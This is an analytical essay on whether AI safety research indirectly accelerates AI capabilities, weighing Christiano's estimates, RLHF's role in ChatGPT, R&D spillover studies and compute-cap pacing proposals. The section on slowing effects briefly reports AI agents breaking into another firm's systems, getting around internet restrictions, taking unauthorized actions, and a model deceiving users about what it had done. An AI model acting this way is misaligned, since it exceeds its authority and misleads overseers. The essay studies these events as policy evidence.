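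Safety funding probably had an influence. Most of Epoch's money reportedly came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. This funding helped the three work together, study what AI systems still couldn't do and become known for that work. They might have done the same elsewhere. If other start-ups would have sold similar training environments anyway, Mechanize has made little difference to the pace of AI progress.

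People had earlier worried about the effect of Epoch's published research. When Epoch announced its launch, a commenter warned that its work could make people more enthusiastic about building larger models, and pointed out that The Economist had shown its results under the title "The blessings of scale". The research could have had this effect even if nobody had ever left Epoch.

After the launch of Mechanize, some people argued that organisations with safety funding should hire only people who share their concerns. This might have prevented the departures, but it would also have made Epoch's forecasts less trustworthy, because a group that agrees about the risks is more likely to miss its own mistakes. One critic agreed that forecasting organisations needed a range of opinions. He was angry because hiring for that range works only if sceptics don't use what they learn to speed up AI.

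### Responsibility for the AI companies

People who don't worry about safety research speeding up AI usually cite Christiano's point that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In 2021 Christiano also pointed out that he accounted for a much larger share of the work that people would lack if AI arrived too soon.

If 50,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, for example, a new person adds 0.002 per cent to the first group or 0.1 per cent to the second, which is 50 times as much. A safety researcher who helps capabilities only by accident adds less than 0.002 per cent.

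Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, replied that this counts everyone as equally influential. She argued that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they must understand some important things about its development that most of the field has got wrong, and so might contribute as much as a much larger group. If one safety researcher's insights contributed as much as ten ordinary capabilities researchers, the ratio in the example above would fall from 50 to 5. Barnes still thought Christiano's overall point stood.

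In a later online discussion, one commenter repeated that safety researchers are only a small part of the capabilities workforce. Another replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a huge share of the past decade's progress, and that both were closely intertwined with safety researchers. If helping to create such companies counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant fraction of all capabilities work in that period, and an estimate of its contribution that leaves out this work will be far too low.

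Some evidence supports including OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the movement's warnings about AI with inspiring Sam Altman to found the company. However, being inspired by a warning is a much weaker link than training in a safety team, and Altman had co-founders, investors and ambitions of his own. Anyone who holds the safety community responsible for everything OpenAI later did must assume that nobody else would have built a similar company soon afterwards.

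Christiano's scepticism doesn't fully answer the argument about companies either. In the same session he said that changing the world a great deal usually takes a lot of effort, so he doubted that people often do it incidentally. This is a good reason to expect the accidental effects of research to be small. But founding a company takes that kind of effort, so his reasoning doesn't apply to founders.

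The first commenter replied that when few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously, safety researchers were a large share of those who did, so they naturally ended up helping to create the companies that pursued it. Now that many researchers and companies take it seriously, he argued, one more person who joins the field through a friend should speed up AI progress much less. He made the same point about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who was a much larger part of the conversation when he was discussing AGI at length in 2008 and had an unusually talented audience. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's role in creating the field of AI safety had still outweighed any acceleration, since extra time is of little use if hardly anyone is working on the problem.

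Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 researchers took AGI seriously in 2015 and half of them came from the safety community. That community would then have supplied half of the people likely to start an AGI company. If 20,000 researchers take AGI seriously today, one more increases their number by only 0.005 per cent. So the safety community could be responsible for a large share of past progress even though a new member now adds almost nothing.

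One commenter replied that many people now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. He argued that people who think for themselves speed up progress by describing what will come next, and that many of them then build it. He thought most researchers, even at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, still didn't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously because the ideas seemed socially odd. Anthropic's staff did, and he believed this had helped the company come from very far behind to catch up with both rivals and perhaps overtake them. He also thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR was speeding up AI progress.

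Anthropic's success has other possible explanations, such as its early focus on business customers. The claim about rival companies also looks dated, since they now work openly on AI that improves itself. But the rejoinder doesn't depend on those two ideas. There are probably other ideas that most researchers dismiss today but a few independent thinkers take seriously.

If the reply is right, the number of alumni in capabilities jobs is a poor measure of the harm, because most alumni would make little difference and almost all of the acceleration would come from a few unusual people. A survey of 72 alumni could easily include none of them. Even if it included one, a founder of a company like Anthropic would add no more to the total than a junior engineer.

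Another commenter, in a separate discussion, objected to counting only the harms this broadly. He argued that if the safety community is blamed for every company it influenced, it should also get credit for warning about AI for years and for being one of the few groups people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these contributions might outweigh all the acceleration caused by DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but he also found it plausible that efforts to expand the field had done more harm than good.

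He judged such efforts mainly by where they send people. He expected programmes to do harm if they largely steer recruits into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and to do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this test, a safety job at an AI company is riskier than the same job at an independent institute. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* drew a similar conclusion and hoped recent recruitment would bring AI companies few new employees.

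## How large the indirect effects are in total

Nobody has measured how much the indirect channels together speed up AI progress. The closest thing to a total is a rough calculation that Paul Christiano gave Dan Hendrycks in their 2023 exchange. Christiano thought that if safety researchers were a tenth of the field and completely ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. Over ten years, 1 per cent is about five weeks. People who add up separate estimates for investment, tools and trained researchers can easily reach a far larger figure. The gap comes partly from disagreement about how AI progress works and partly from mistakes in the addition.

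### Why the channels are hard to add up

Replaceability can change an estimate more than anything else. Suppose a safety technique makes progress 2 per cent faster for as long as developers have it. It saves about ten weeks if nobody else would have invented it for ten years, but only about one week if another team would have invented it a year later.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" for claims about ChatGPT. He thought that RLHF becomes more important to companies over time, but that someone else is also increasingly certain to have developed it by then. Anyone who judges the inventors' influence by how heavily companies rely on RLHF today will therefore overestimate that influence.

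The correction applies to several channels. A team that invented the technique a year later would also have ended up with a product, some software and experienced engineers, so an estimate that discounts only the product is too high. The discount can still differ between channels. A company that developed RLHF purely for profit might have kept its code secret, in which case safety researchers added more to public software than to commercial products.

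Double counting is the next problem. Suppose a technique brings a company $1 billion in extra revenue, investors respond by putting in another $3 billion, and the company spends all $4 billion on chips and staff. If the commercial channel is estimated from the company's spending, it comes to $4 billion, and adding $3 billion for the investment channel gives $7 billion, which counts the investors' money twice. People can be counted twice too. If the company uses the money to hire a graduate of a safety programme, and rivals copy the software she writes, she could appear under investment, trained researchers and tools. It is safer to count how much extra computing power developers used, how many extra hours of research they did, and which ideas they had sooner. Each chip then counts once, whoever paid for it, but nobody keeps records in that form.

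Events with many causes create a different difficulty. ChatGPT needed a good base model, further training and a website that anyone could use. If it would have failed had any one of these been missing, each gets full credit for the effect, and the credit adds up to 300 per cent. Oliver Habryka, Christiano's critic in the RLHF debate, agreed that better chips deserve some credit if one traces causes back far enough, but said that their share and ChatGPT's weren't meant to add up to 100 per cent. That is a reasonable way to judge one cause, but the resulting figures can't be added to get a total.

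The opposite mistake is also possible. If two safety teams invent the same thing in the same month, each is fully replaceable and gets no credit, even though the invention would not have happened without at least one of them. Removing all safety research at once, as the definition of the total effect requires, avoids both mistakes. But that means imagining a world without the field, and perhaps without OpenAI, and few people would trust their guesses about such a world.

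Christiano gave Hendrycks a good example of how much depends on the other causes. Anthropic had trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out. It used the chatbot for research and generated almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Much the same technique had little effect on investment when Anthropic used it and a large effect when OpenAI did. Christiano concluded that critics should object when a company deliberately creates hype, rather than when safety research makes a product better. The example shows that the research was not enough to cause the boom in investment. The researchers still bear some responsibility, though, because they could have foreseen that some company would choose publicity.

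### Christiano's estimate

Christiano guessed that 10 per cent more people working on capabilities research would speed up progress by about 3 per cent. The gain is smaller than the increase in staff because researchers crowd one another, and because progress also depends on computing power, which new staff don't bring. He put the gain from adding the same number of safety researchers at less than 1 per cent, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

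The last step implies that a safety researcher speeds up AI less than about a third as much as a capabilities researcher does. In a separate comment, Christiano guessed a tenth. He had the impression that many people in the safety community would say the two contribute about equally, or even that someone doing good alignment work contributes ten times as much. The table shows what each ratio would mean if progress grows with research effort to the power of 0.31, so that 10 per cent more effort produces 3 per cent more progress.

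| A safety researcher's contribution to capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher's | Speed-up if there is 1 safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers | Speed-up if there are 10 for every 100 | Time saved over ten years in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.6 weeks |
| One third | 0.1% | 1% | 5 weeks |
| Equal | 0.3% | 3% | 15 weeks |
| Ten times | 3% | 24% | Nearly 2 years |

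Christiano used the lower ratio, 10 per cent, to compare the harm of this acceleration with the benefit of the research. He supposed that safety researchers are between 1 and 10 per cent of all AI researchers, and that a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of progress in safety research does good, because every other kind of preparation that reduces the risk also loses a month. If safety researchers are 10 per cent of the total, they add 10 per cent × 10 per cent = 1 per cent of a month to capabilities for each month of safety progress, and the harm is ten times that, or 10 per cent of the benefit. If they are 1 per cent of the total, the harm is 1 per cent of the benefit.

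He then argued that even this was too high, because capabilities research is less than 30 per cent of what brings powerful AI closer. Better chips, what companies learn from their products, and more skilled people entering the industry also contribute, and most of this would happen whatever safety researchers did. The correction lowers the range to between 0.3 and 3 per cent, and his own estimate was about 1 per cent. Applying it to the first estimate as well would count computing power twice, because the step from 10 per cent more people to 3 per cent more progress already allows for it.

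### Testing the premises

The assumption that safety researchers are a tenth of the field favours the critics, since Christiano's range went down to 1 per cent. The 3 per cent is only a guess. If skilled people were the main bottleneck, 10 per cent more of them might speed up progress by almost 10 per cent, and the 1 per cent in the table would become about 3 per cent. If computing power were nearly the only thing that mattered, all the figures would be smaller.

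One commenter told Paul Christiano that some of the most valuable ideas seemed to come from people worried about safety, because they were unusually able to picture AGI and looked for designs more interesting than ever larger networks. His main example was Christiano's work on human feedback, and he expected interpretability to become another. Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought most were irrelevant to progress. He thought capabilities researchers have plenty too, and that the whole field persistently overrates clever ideas compared with spending more on larger models. In his view, safety-minded people had sped up AI almost entirely by correcting this error sooner, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that on purpose, so it wasn't a side effect of safety research.

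Later events partly support each of them. RLHF's role in training reasoning models makes the commenter's main example look stronger than it did in 2023, but interpretability still has no comparable publicly known success. A ratio of ten still seems implausible as an average. It could be right for a few people, and if their influence was large enough, they would mostly determine the average.

A bigger weakness is that Christiano's calculation treats safety research as a quantity of labour. Ten researchers who make a product fit to sell may attract billions of dollars for chips, and the size of their team doesn't limit that sum. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI progress by one to four weeks, which is not much less than the five weeks he would allow, at most, for everything a large safety field does in ten years. The two estimates are compatible only if safety research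 deserves a modest part of the credit for ChatGPT, as he believed. His 1 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for the effect of tools, ideas and help with engineering, but weak evidence about the effect of the investment that safety research attracts.

The calculation also measures research effort by the number of people, who now do a smaller share of the work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that in four years AI has gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Suppose that AI does 80 per cent of the research and people do 20 per cent, and that one can replace the other. Then 10 per cent more people increase total effort by 2 per cent, which speeds up progress by 0.6 per cent instead of 3 per cent. By this reasoning, safety researchers' accidental contributions as workers matter less than they did in 2023.

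Their effect on the AI that does the work could matter more. To use invented figures, if safety training made research agents 5 per cent more productive, for example because engineers had to check less of the agents' work, total effort would rise by 4 per cent and progress would speed up by 1.2 per cent. That is more than Christiano's limit for the whole field, and it wouldn't require any customers or investors. Safety training could just as well make agents slower. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between agents that stay within what the user has authorised and agents that keep going when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

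Faster progress also reduces how much time a given percentage speed-up takes off the wait for powerful AI. If powerful AI is two years away instead of ten, a 1 per cent speed-up brings it forward by about one week rather than five. But each week lost may matter more, as Christiano also expected. His factor of ten was a guess about 2023.

### Spillovers from medical and energy research

Hendrycks thought safety's commercial value has a very small effect compared with direct work on capabilities. In other fields, effects that are hard to trace have often turned out larger than the obvious ones.

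*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) tracked 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. A grant can lead to a patent directly, when the scientists it funds patent their own invention and acknowledge the funding, as American law requires. It can also lead to one indirectly, when a company's patent cites a paper that the grant supported. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants had a direct link to a patent, while 31 per cent had an indirect one. Less than 1 per cent had a direct link to a patent on an approved drug, and 5 per cent had an indirect one.

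Companies' patents cited work from 35 per cent of the grants aimed at a disease and 30 per cent of the others, so the purpose of the research made little difference. If AI research is similar, companies may find a use for a safety researcher's work even if she had none in mind.

Li and colleagues point out, however, that applicants cite earlier work for legal reasons and may cite too much of it. On the other hand, their method misses the effects of training scientists and of papers that influenced a patent only through another paper. They also could not tell which patents companies would have filed without the grants.

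Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, came closer to measuring cause and effect by studying US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states automatically gave extra money to any local firm that won a federal grant, largely for reasons unrelated to the project's quality, so the researchers could compare technologies that had received the same federal funding but different amounts from the states. They counted all later patents in the relevant technologies, whether or not those patents cited the funded work. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more, about 60 per cent of them in the United States. Many were in areas quite different from those the grants had targeted.

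The ratio depends heavily on which patents one counts. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* gives results from an earlier version of the study, which covered only American patents. Other firms produced 2.5 patents for each one from a grant recipient when the analysis included loosely related technologies, but only 0.5 when it was limited to technologies that closely matched the grant's aims. With the narrower set, counting other firms' patents lowered the estimated cost of a patent from $3.5 million to $2.3 million, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the difference could be due to chance.

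The earlier version also found that some spillovers were negative. Inventors in the recipient's state produced more patents, but inventors in the rest of the country produced 0.6 to 0.8 fewer for each patent by a recipient, perhaps because firms gave up on technologies where a competitor had gained an advantage. An AI company might likewise drop a project if a rival's safety technique made the rival's product hard to beat.

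These studies are good evidence that indirect effects can exceed direct ones, but they don't provide a multiplier for AI safety. Both programmes paid for research that people hoped would become useful technology, so the direct effect was well above zero. Many safety techniques have a direct effect on capabilities of about zero or less. Tripling that effect would still give about zero or less, even if the effect through the commercial channel were large. The studies also use "direct" differently, to refer to patents by the people who received the money.

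AI also differs in its speed and bottlenecks. Patents that cite NIH research keep appearing for up to 25 years after a grant, and an AI idea that takes that long to spread may arrive too late to matter. Ideas may spread much faster between a few AI companies that hire one another's staff. But an extra idea speeds up AI only if someone has the computing power to test and use it, and we can learn little about that from grants to small energy firms.

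### When safety research slows AI down

Safety tests can keep a more capable model off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September after the model fell short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes carried out tasks without permission. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. The tests had no direct effect on its capabilities, but they kept OpenAI from making money on it.

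The cancellation probably affected progress less than the headlines suggest. Mint calls it a rare case and reports that OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, and that Anthropic released its new Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. Customers who didn't want to wait could therefore pay a rival that was also building more capable AI.

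Pauses in training affect research more directly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After incidents of its own, Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of this training has since resumed. In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot.

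Suppose a two-week pause stops half of a company's research, and the company is responsible for a third of progress at the frontier. The pause then delays frontier progress by 2 × ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a week, or a little over two days. The delay would be shorter if researchers used the idle chips for something else. Several such pauses could offset Christiano's lowest estimates of acceleration, but not Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT.

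Safety research is also only partly responsible for these delays. The company's own alignment tests led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so safety research fairly clearly contributed to that delay. The pauses, however, followed break-ins, and a company whose agents have attacked another firm would probably stop to investigate even if it employed no safety researchers. Safety researchers may have made the pauses longer by explaining what had gone wrong and what else might go wrong.

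A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei called for one in September 2026 partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI systems were shortening the time between generations of models. Under his proposal, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, which each company can do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, for example on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output. If the courts decided that it had no other purpose, a good safety reason would probably not make it legal.

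Christiano once estimated how long concern about AI would delay its development. He expected three to six months if the risks looked significant but rather subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario where things go badly. Either delay would be far longer than the acceleration he attributes to safety research. But it would depend on companies and governments acting on the evidence, and they might react to accidents more than to research. If only careful companies slowed down, overall progress would also be delayed less than their own, because the others would keep going.

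### Estimates by channel

Excluding the founding of AI companies, estimates of the total speed-up over a ten-year period range from a few days to about three months. The upper figure combines five weeks for the work of safety researchers (Christiano's limit) with eight weeks for RLHF's part in ChatGPT (the top of Habryka's range), and probably counts some of the work on RLHF twice. The lower figure assumes that safety researchers are 1 per cent of the field, contribute a tenth as much to capabilities as other researchers, and made little difference to ChatGPT. Slowing effects could make the lower figure negative, and a coordinated slowdown of three months would cancel even the upper figure if safety research were responsible for all of it.

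The rows below overlap, so their figures don't add up to a total.

| Channel | Best estimate | Kind of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and investment | From a small part of 1–4 weeks to 4–8 weeks for RLHF's share of ChatGPT; no figure for other techniques | Informal estimates by Christiano and Habryka | Whether ChatGPT added one sum of money or started the boom earlier, and whether supervised fine-tuning would have done as well |
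| Tools, benchmarks and ideas | Probably small in most known cases; no figure for the total | Published code, citations and company documents | How soon others would have produced the same things, and what companies use in secret |
| All accidental contributions by safety researchers as workers | Less than 1 per cent, or about 5 weeks in ten years | Christiano's calculation from general premises | How much a safety researcher adds compared with a capabilities researcher |
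| Alumni in ordinary capabilities jobs | Very small; 1.4 per cent of those who answered one survey worked on capabilities | A survey with a 46 per cent response rate | Who didn't reply, and what the alumni would have done otherwise |
| Founding AI companies | Possibly larger than everything else here; no credible figure | The histories of a few companies | Whether to call it a side effect, and where the staff and money would have gone |
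| Cancelled releases and paused training | A slowdown of days, perhaps a few weeks | Company statements and news reports from 2026 | Whether safety research or the accidents themselves caused the delays |
| Coordinated slowdown | A delay of months, if it happens | Public calls by company leaders and Christiano's forecast | Whether companies can agree legally, and whether their rivals would join |

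## Rules that count only measurable capability effects

With estimates of the indirect effects this rough, a safety researcher might reasonably ignore them and judge her work by its direct effect alone. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for roughly this rule in 2022. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can measure how a method changes a model's general capabilities, so they don't have to rely on intuition.
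2. Safety has commercial value and could therefore bring dangerous AI closer, but this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.
3. Anyone who objected to every indirect effect would have to object to all safety research, and even to talking about existential risk, because that also draws attention and money to AI.

They conclude that the main question about any safety method should be what it does to general capabilities.

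The premise about measurement is mostly right, although a poor baseline or a badly chosen test can distort even the direct effect. The premise about size is weaker than it looks because it compares safety research with capabilities research, which helps someone choosing between a safety job and a capabilities job but not someone choosing between two safety projects. Suppose one project would remove the last obstacle to selling a medical chatbot, the other would study a theoretical question about goals, and neither would change a model's test scores. Any effect they had on AI progress would be indirect and could differ greatly between them, but both would score zero under the rule.

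The third premise shows that a ban on indirect effects would be absurd, but not that researchers should count those effects as zero, since they could give small effects a small weight.

A better reason for the rule is that other people can check whether a researcher has followed it. A reviewer can rerun a capability test but can't easily disprove a researcher's estimate of her project's effect on investment, which is a guess about something in which she has an interest. Good intentions also don't count under the rule. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that research with a safety goal may be indistinguishable from capabilities research if it only moves models along the existing trend.

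### Measuring both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes scores that tend to rise with general capabilities. Suppose that among existing image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point more on anomaly detection. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of detection has only followed the trend, while one that adds 5 points of detection and none of accuracy has made safety progress the field would not have made by default. In their actual plot, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 per cent on detection if the trend held, so a higher score would require methods that beat the trend.

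The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, bases one of its research principles on this advice. Under that principle, its researchers should improve safety without advancing general capabilities.

Hendrycks and Woodside don't recommend safety methods that make models less capable, because companies would be less likely to use them. This argument relies on an indirect effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count indirect effects when they value research that improves a field's safety culture or sets a precedent, and they call such second-order effects "integral to any successful effort toward risk reduction". It is hard to see why indirect effects should count when they help safety but not when they speed up AI.

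They also consider the objection that safety work might create a false sense of safety and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, but that the field should guard against this problem in the future. The leading companies now have safety teams, so the objection is stronger.

Another objection is that a team with unusually pure motives should advance capabilities itself to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think the same resources might reduce risk more if used for safety research.

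### Weighing safety against acceleration

Christiano would instead score a project by its safety progress minus X times its acceleration. In his example, a project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration can score higher than a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration, but a ban on capability externalities would always rule out the first.

Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly ask researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", and suggest avoiding externalities altogether as a more cautious option. The implications depend on whether researchers apply the ratio to one project or to the whole field, as this example with invented numbers shows.

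| Project | Safety progress | Acceleration | The project's own ratio | Christiano's score if X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 2.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |

If researchers rank projects by their own ratios, C comes first, although it achieves the least. But suppose the ratio is S/K, where S is all the safety progress the field has made and K is all its progress on capabilities. A small project that adds s to S and k to K changes this ratio by approximately

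(s − (S/K) × k) / K.

The part in the outer brackets is Christiano's score with X equal to S/K. On this reading, the two sides use the same method and can disagree only about X. Only the cautious version, which allows no externalities, conflicts with Christiano's.

The mixed project isn't always the better one on his own figures. In his rough calculation, a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If the units in his example are months, X is 10, so the mixed project scores 10 − 10 = 0, which is lower than the project with no acceleration. He still opposes a ban because he thinks typical safety research causes far less acceleration than the mixed project does. He estimates the harm at about 1 per cent of the benefit, or roughly one month of acceleration for every thousand months of safety progress.

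How much safety work a ban would sacrifice depends on whether good projects without externalities are easy to find. A researcher loses nothing if her best project without externalities is as good as her best project with them, but she loses nine tenths of what she could have achieved if it accomplishes only a tenth as much. Hendrycks and Woodside think that more than a dozen lines of research have few or no externalities. They accept that advancing capabilities somewhat to improve safety could sometimes be worthwhile, especially if safety progress ever became impossible otherwise.

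One writer in an online discussion preferred to draw the line at intention. He asked people to stop directly and deliberately advancing the capabilities frontier, but said he was not asking them to avoid every action that might advance it. This rule is easy to follow and doesn't require anyone to predict how others will use their work, but it would permit accidental contributions of any size.

### Limits on compute for capabilities work

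The question of what counts as capabilities work became practical in 2026. Several proposals to slow AI would limit the computing power, or *compute*, that companies may use for such work, so someone has to decide which uses the limit covers.

The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to temporarily pause improvements to the most advanced models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running finished models). IFP, a think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and talent away from automated AI research if it passes certain danger thresholds. Companies could move these resources to serving customers and developing new applications, or to safety.

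*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a more detailed plan. Each company would record every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and classify the jobs with help from AI and human reviewers. It would then publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Any use that improves capabilities counts as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Examples are experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with either. Serving customers counts only if the company later trains on the results.

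The table shows how the company in their example divides its compute, in per cent, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4 | 11 |
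| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66** | **20** |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

Larsen and Dean's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, unlike Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Suppose a safety experiment uses 1,000 hours of chip time and makes the model very slightly better at reasoning. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, this is a very small externality. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, all 1,000 hours count as capabilities work, the same as 1,000 hours spent training the company's next model.

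This makes safety research with side effects compete with ordinary capabilities research for limited compute. If the safety team gets the compute, its experiment displaces work that would probably have advanced capabilities more, so the company's capabilities progress slows overall. But the company decides who gets the compute, and one that wants the strongest possible model will probably turn the safety team down.

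In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain why one might accept this drawback. They want a definition that slows AI when companies have to obey it, still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it, and is simple enough for experts to agree on. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would achieve all of this. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and knowledge of what AI can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather include an activity that doesn't speed up AI than exclude one that does. They don't claim that their categories show whether a particular activity improves capabilities.

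A company could break such a rule without anyone lying, for example if teams gradually learn to describe their work in ways that keep it out of the capabilities total. On their website for the proposal, Larsen and Dean suggest that each disclosure include descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the non-capabilities research compute were in the wrong category, the chance of picking at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If only 1 per cent were, the chance would be 26 per cent. The auditor would also have to recognise the mistake from the description. With further measures, Larsen and Dean think the error could be kept to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

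### What a compute ledger leaves out

In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. This counts as a move away from capabilities, but the company can spend the revenue from those customers on more chips. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research then lets some of the new chips go to that research.

It is unclear how much revenue would rise. A company that sold 2.7 times as much at today's prices would earn 2.7 times the revenue, but it might have to cut prices to find the extra buyers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, cites estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises short-run demand for language models by only slightly more than 1 per cent. If the figure is 1.1 per cent, selling 2.7 times as much raises revenue by about 9 per cent. However, Anthropic has told investors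 that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so it might not need to cut prices much.

While a cap holds, extra revenue matters much less than it would otherwise. Suppose a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities and then has to reduce this to 15 per cent. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its capabilities compute will always be at the level it would have reached 12.8 months earlier without the cap:

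6 × log₂(66/15) = 12.8 months.

This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, though a delay in compute need not produce an equal delay in capabilities.

If the extra sales let the company double its compute every five months instead of six, it reaches its old level of capabilities compute after 10.7 months rather than 12.8. It needs more than five years to catch up with where it would have been without the cap. Only 15 of every 100 extra chips can go to capabilities research, compared with 66 without the cap. If the cap were a fixed amount of compute instead of a share, none of the extra chips could.

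The revenue matters more once the cap ends. The company could then move chips from customers to research and raise its capabilities compute 4.4 times almost immediately. If higher sales had doubled the total number of chips, the jump would be twice as large. Gan similarly argues that chips accumulate during a pause, so AI passes through the dangerous capability levels faster afterwards. Whether the commercial channel undermines a cap therefore depends mainly on what replaces the cap.

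A ledger of chip time also leaves out people and reputation. A safety programme might train an engineer who gets better results from the same chips, and a company known for its caution might attract engineers and investors. A cap limits what these people can do with new chips, but not how well they use the permitted ones. If only a few companies were capped, a good reputation for the whole industry could also bring money to their uncapped rivals. IFP's proposal is unusual in mentioning talent as well as compute. However, people are harder to count than chips, and an engineer who moves to a customer product still knows how to train a model.

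These rules can also miss ideas that take little compute to develop. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a rule about compute. But the tests based on induction heads used small models and still influenced the design of new architectures. If an idea halved the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, it would have the same effect as six months of growth in the example above, with or without a cap, yet the research behind it might barely show up on the ledger.

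### A safety share fixed in advance

Gan models what happens when a regulator fixes the share of compute that goes to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the model, a single AI company divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Its compute doubles every six months. If nobody intervenes, 50 per cent goes to capabilities, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers, and AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in this case at 75 per cent, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project that Gan doesn't present as an estimate.

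The regulator wants to minimise the risk but can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or cost customers more than a set amount of service. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. They differ, for example, in how productive it is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. In three of them, safety research also speeds up capabilities. Gan calls this a *spillover* and assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capabilities compute would. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 per cent then speeds up progress by a factor of

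√((50 + 0.2 × 14.5) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)) = 1.018,

or 1.8 per cent, because in the model the pace grows with the square root of research compute.

Gan compared 11,804 fixed ways of dividing the compute to find the one with the smallest worst-case *regret*. A division's regret is the extra risk it carries compared with the division a regulator would choose from the same list if they already knew how safety research worked. In the main case, where customers can use all the compute that becomes free after the 18 months, the regulator chooses 50 per cent for capabilities, 14.5 for safety and 35.5 for customers. The table gives the results for four of the 13 possibilities.

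| How safety research works | Risk with the fixed shares | Lowest risk if the regulator knew | Regret in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.05% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 88.38% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| Baseline, with spillover | 58.68% | 53.24% | 5.44 |
| More productive as total compute grows, with spillover | 36.18% | 30.28% | 5.90 |

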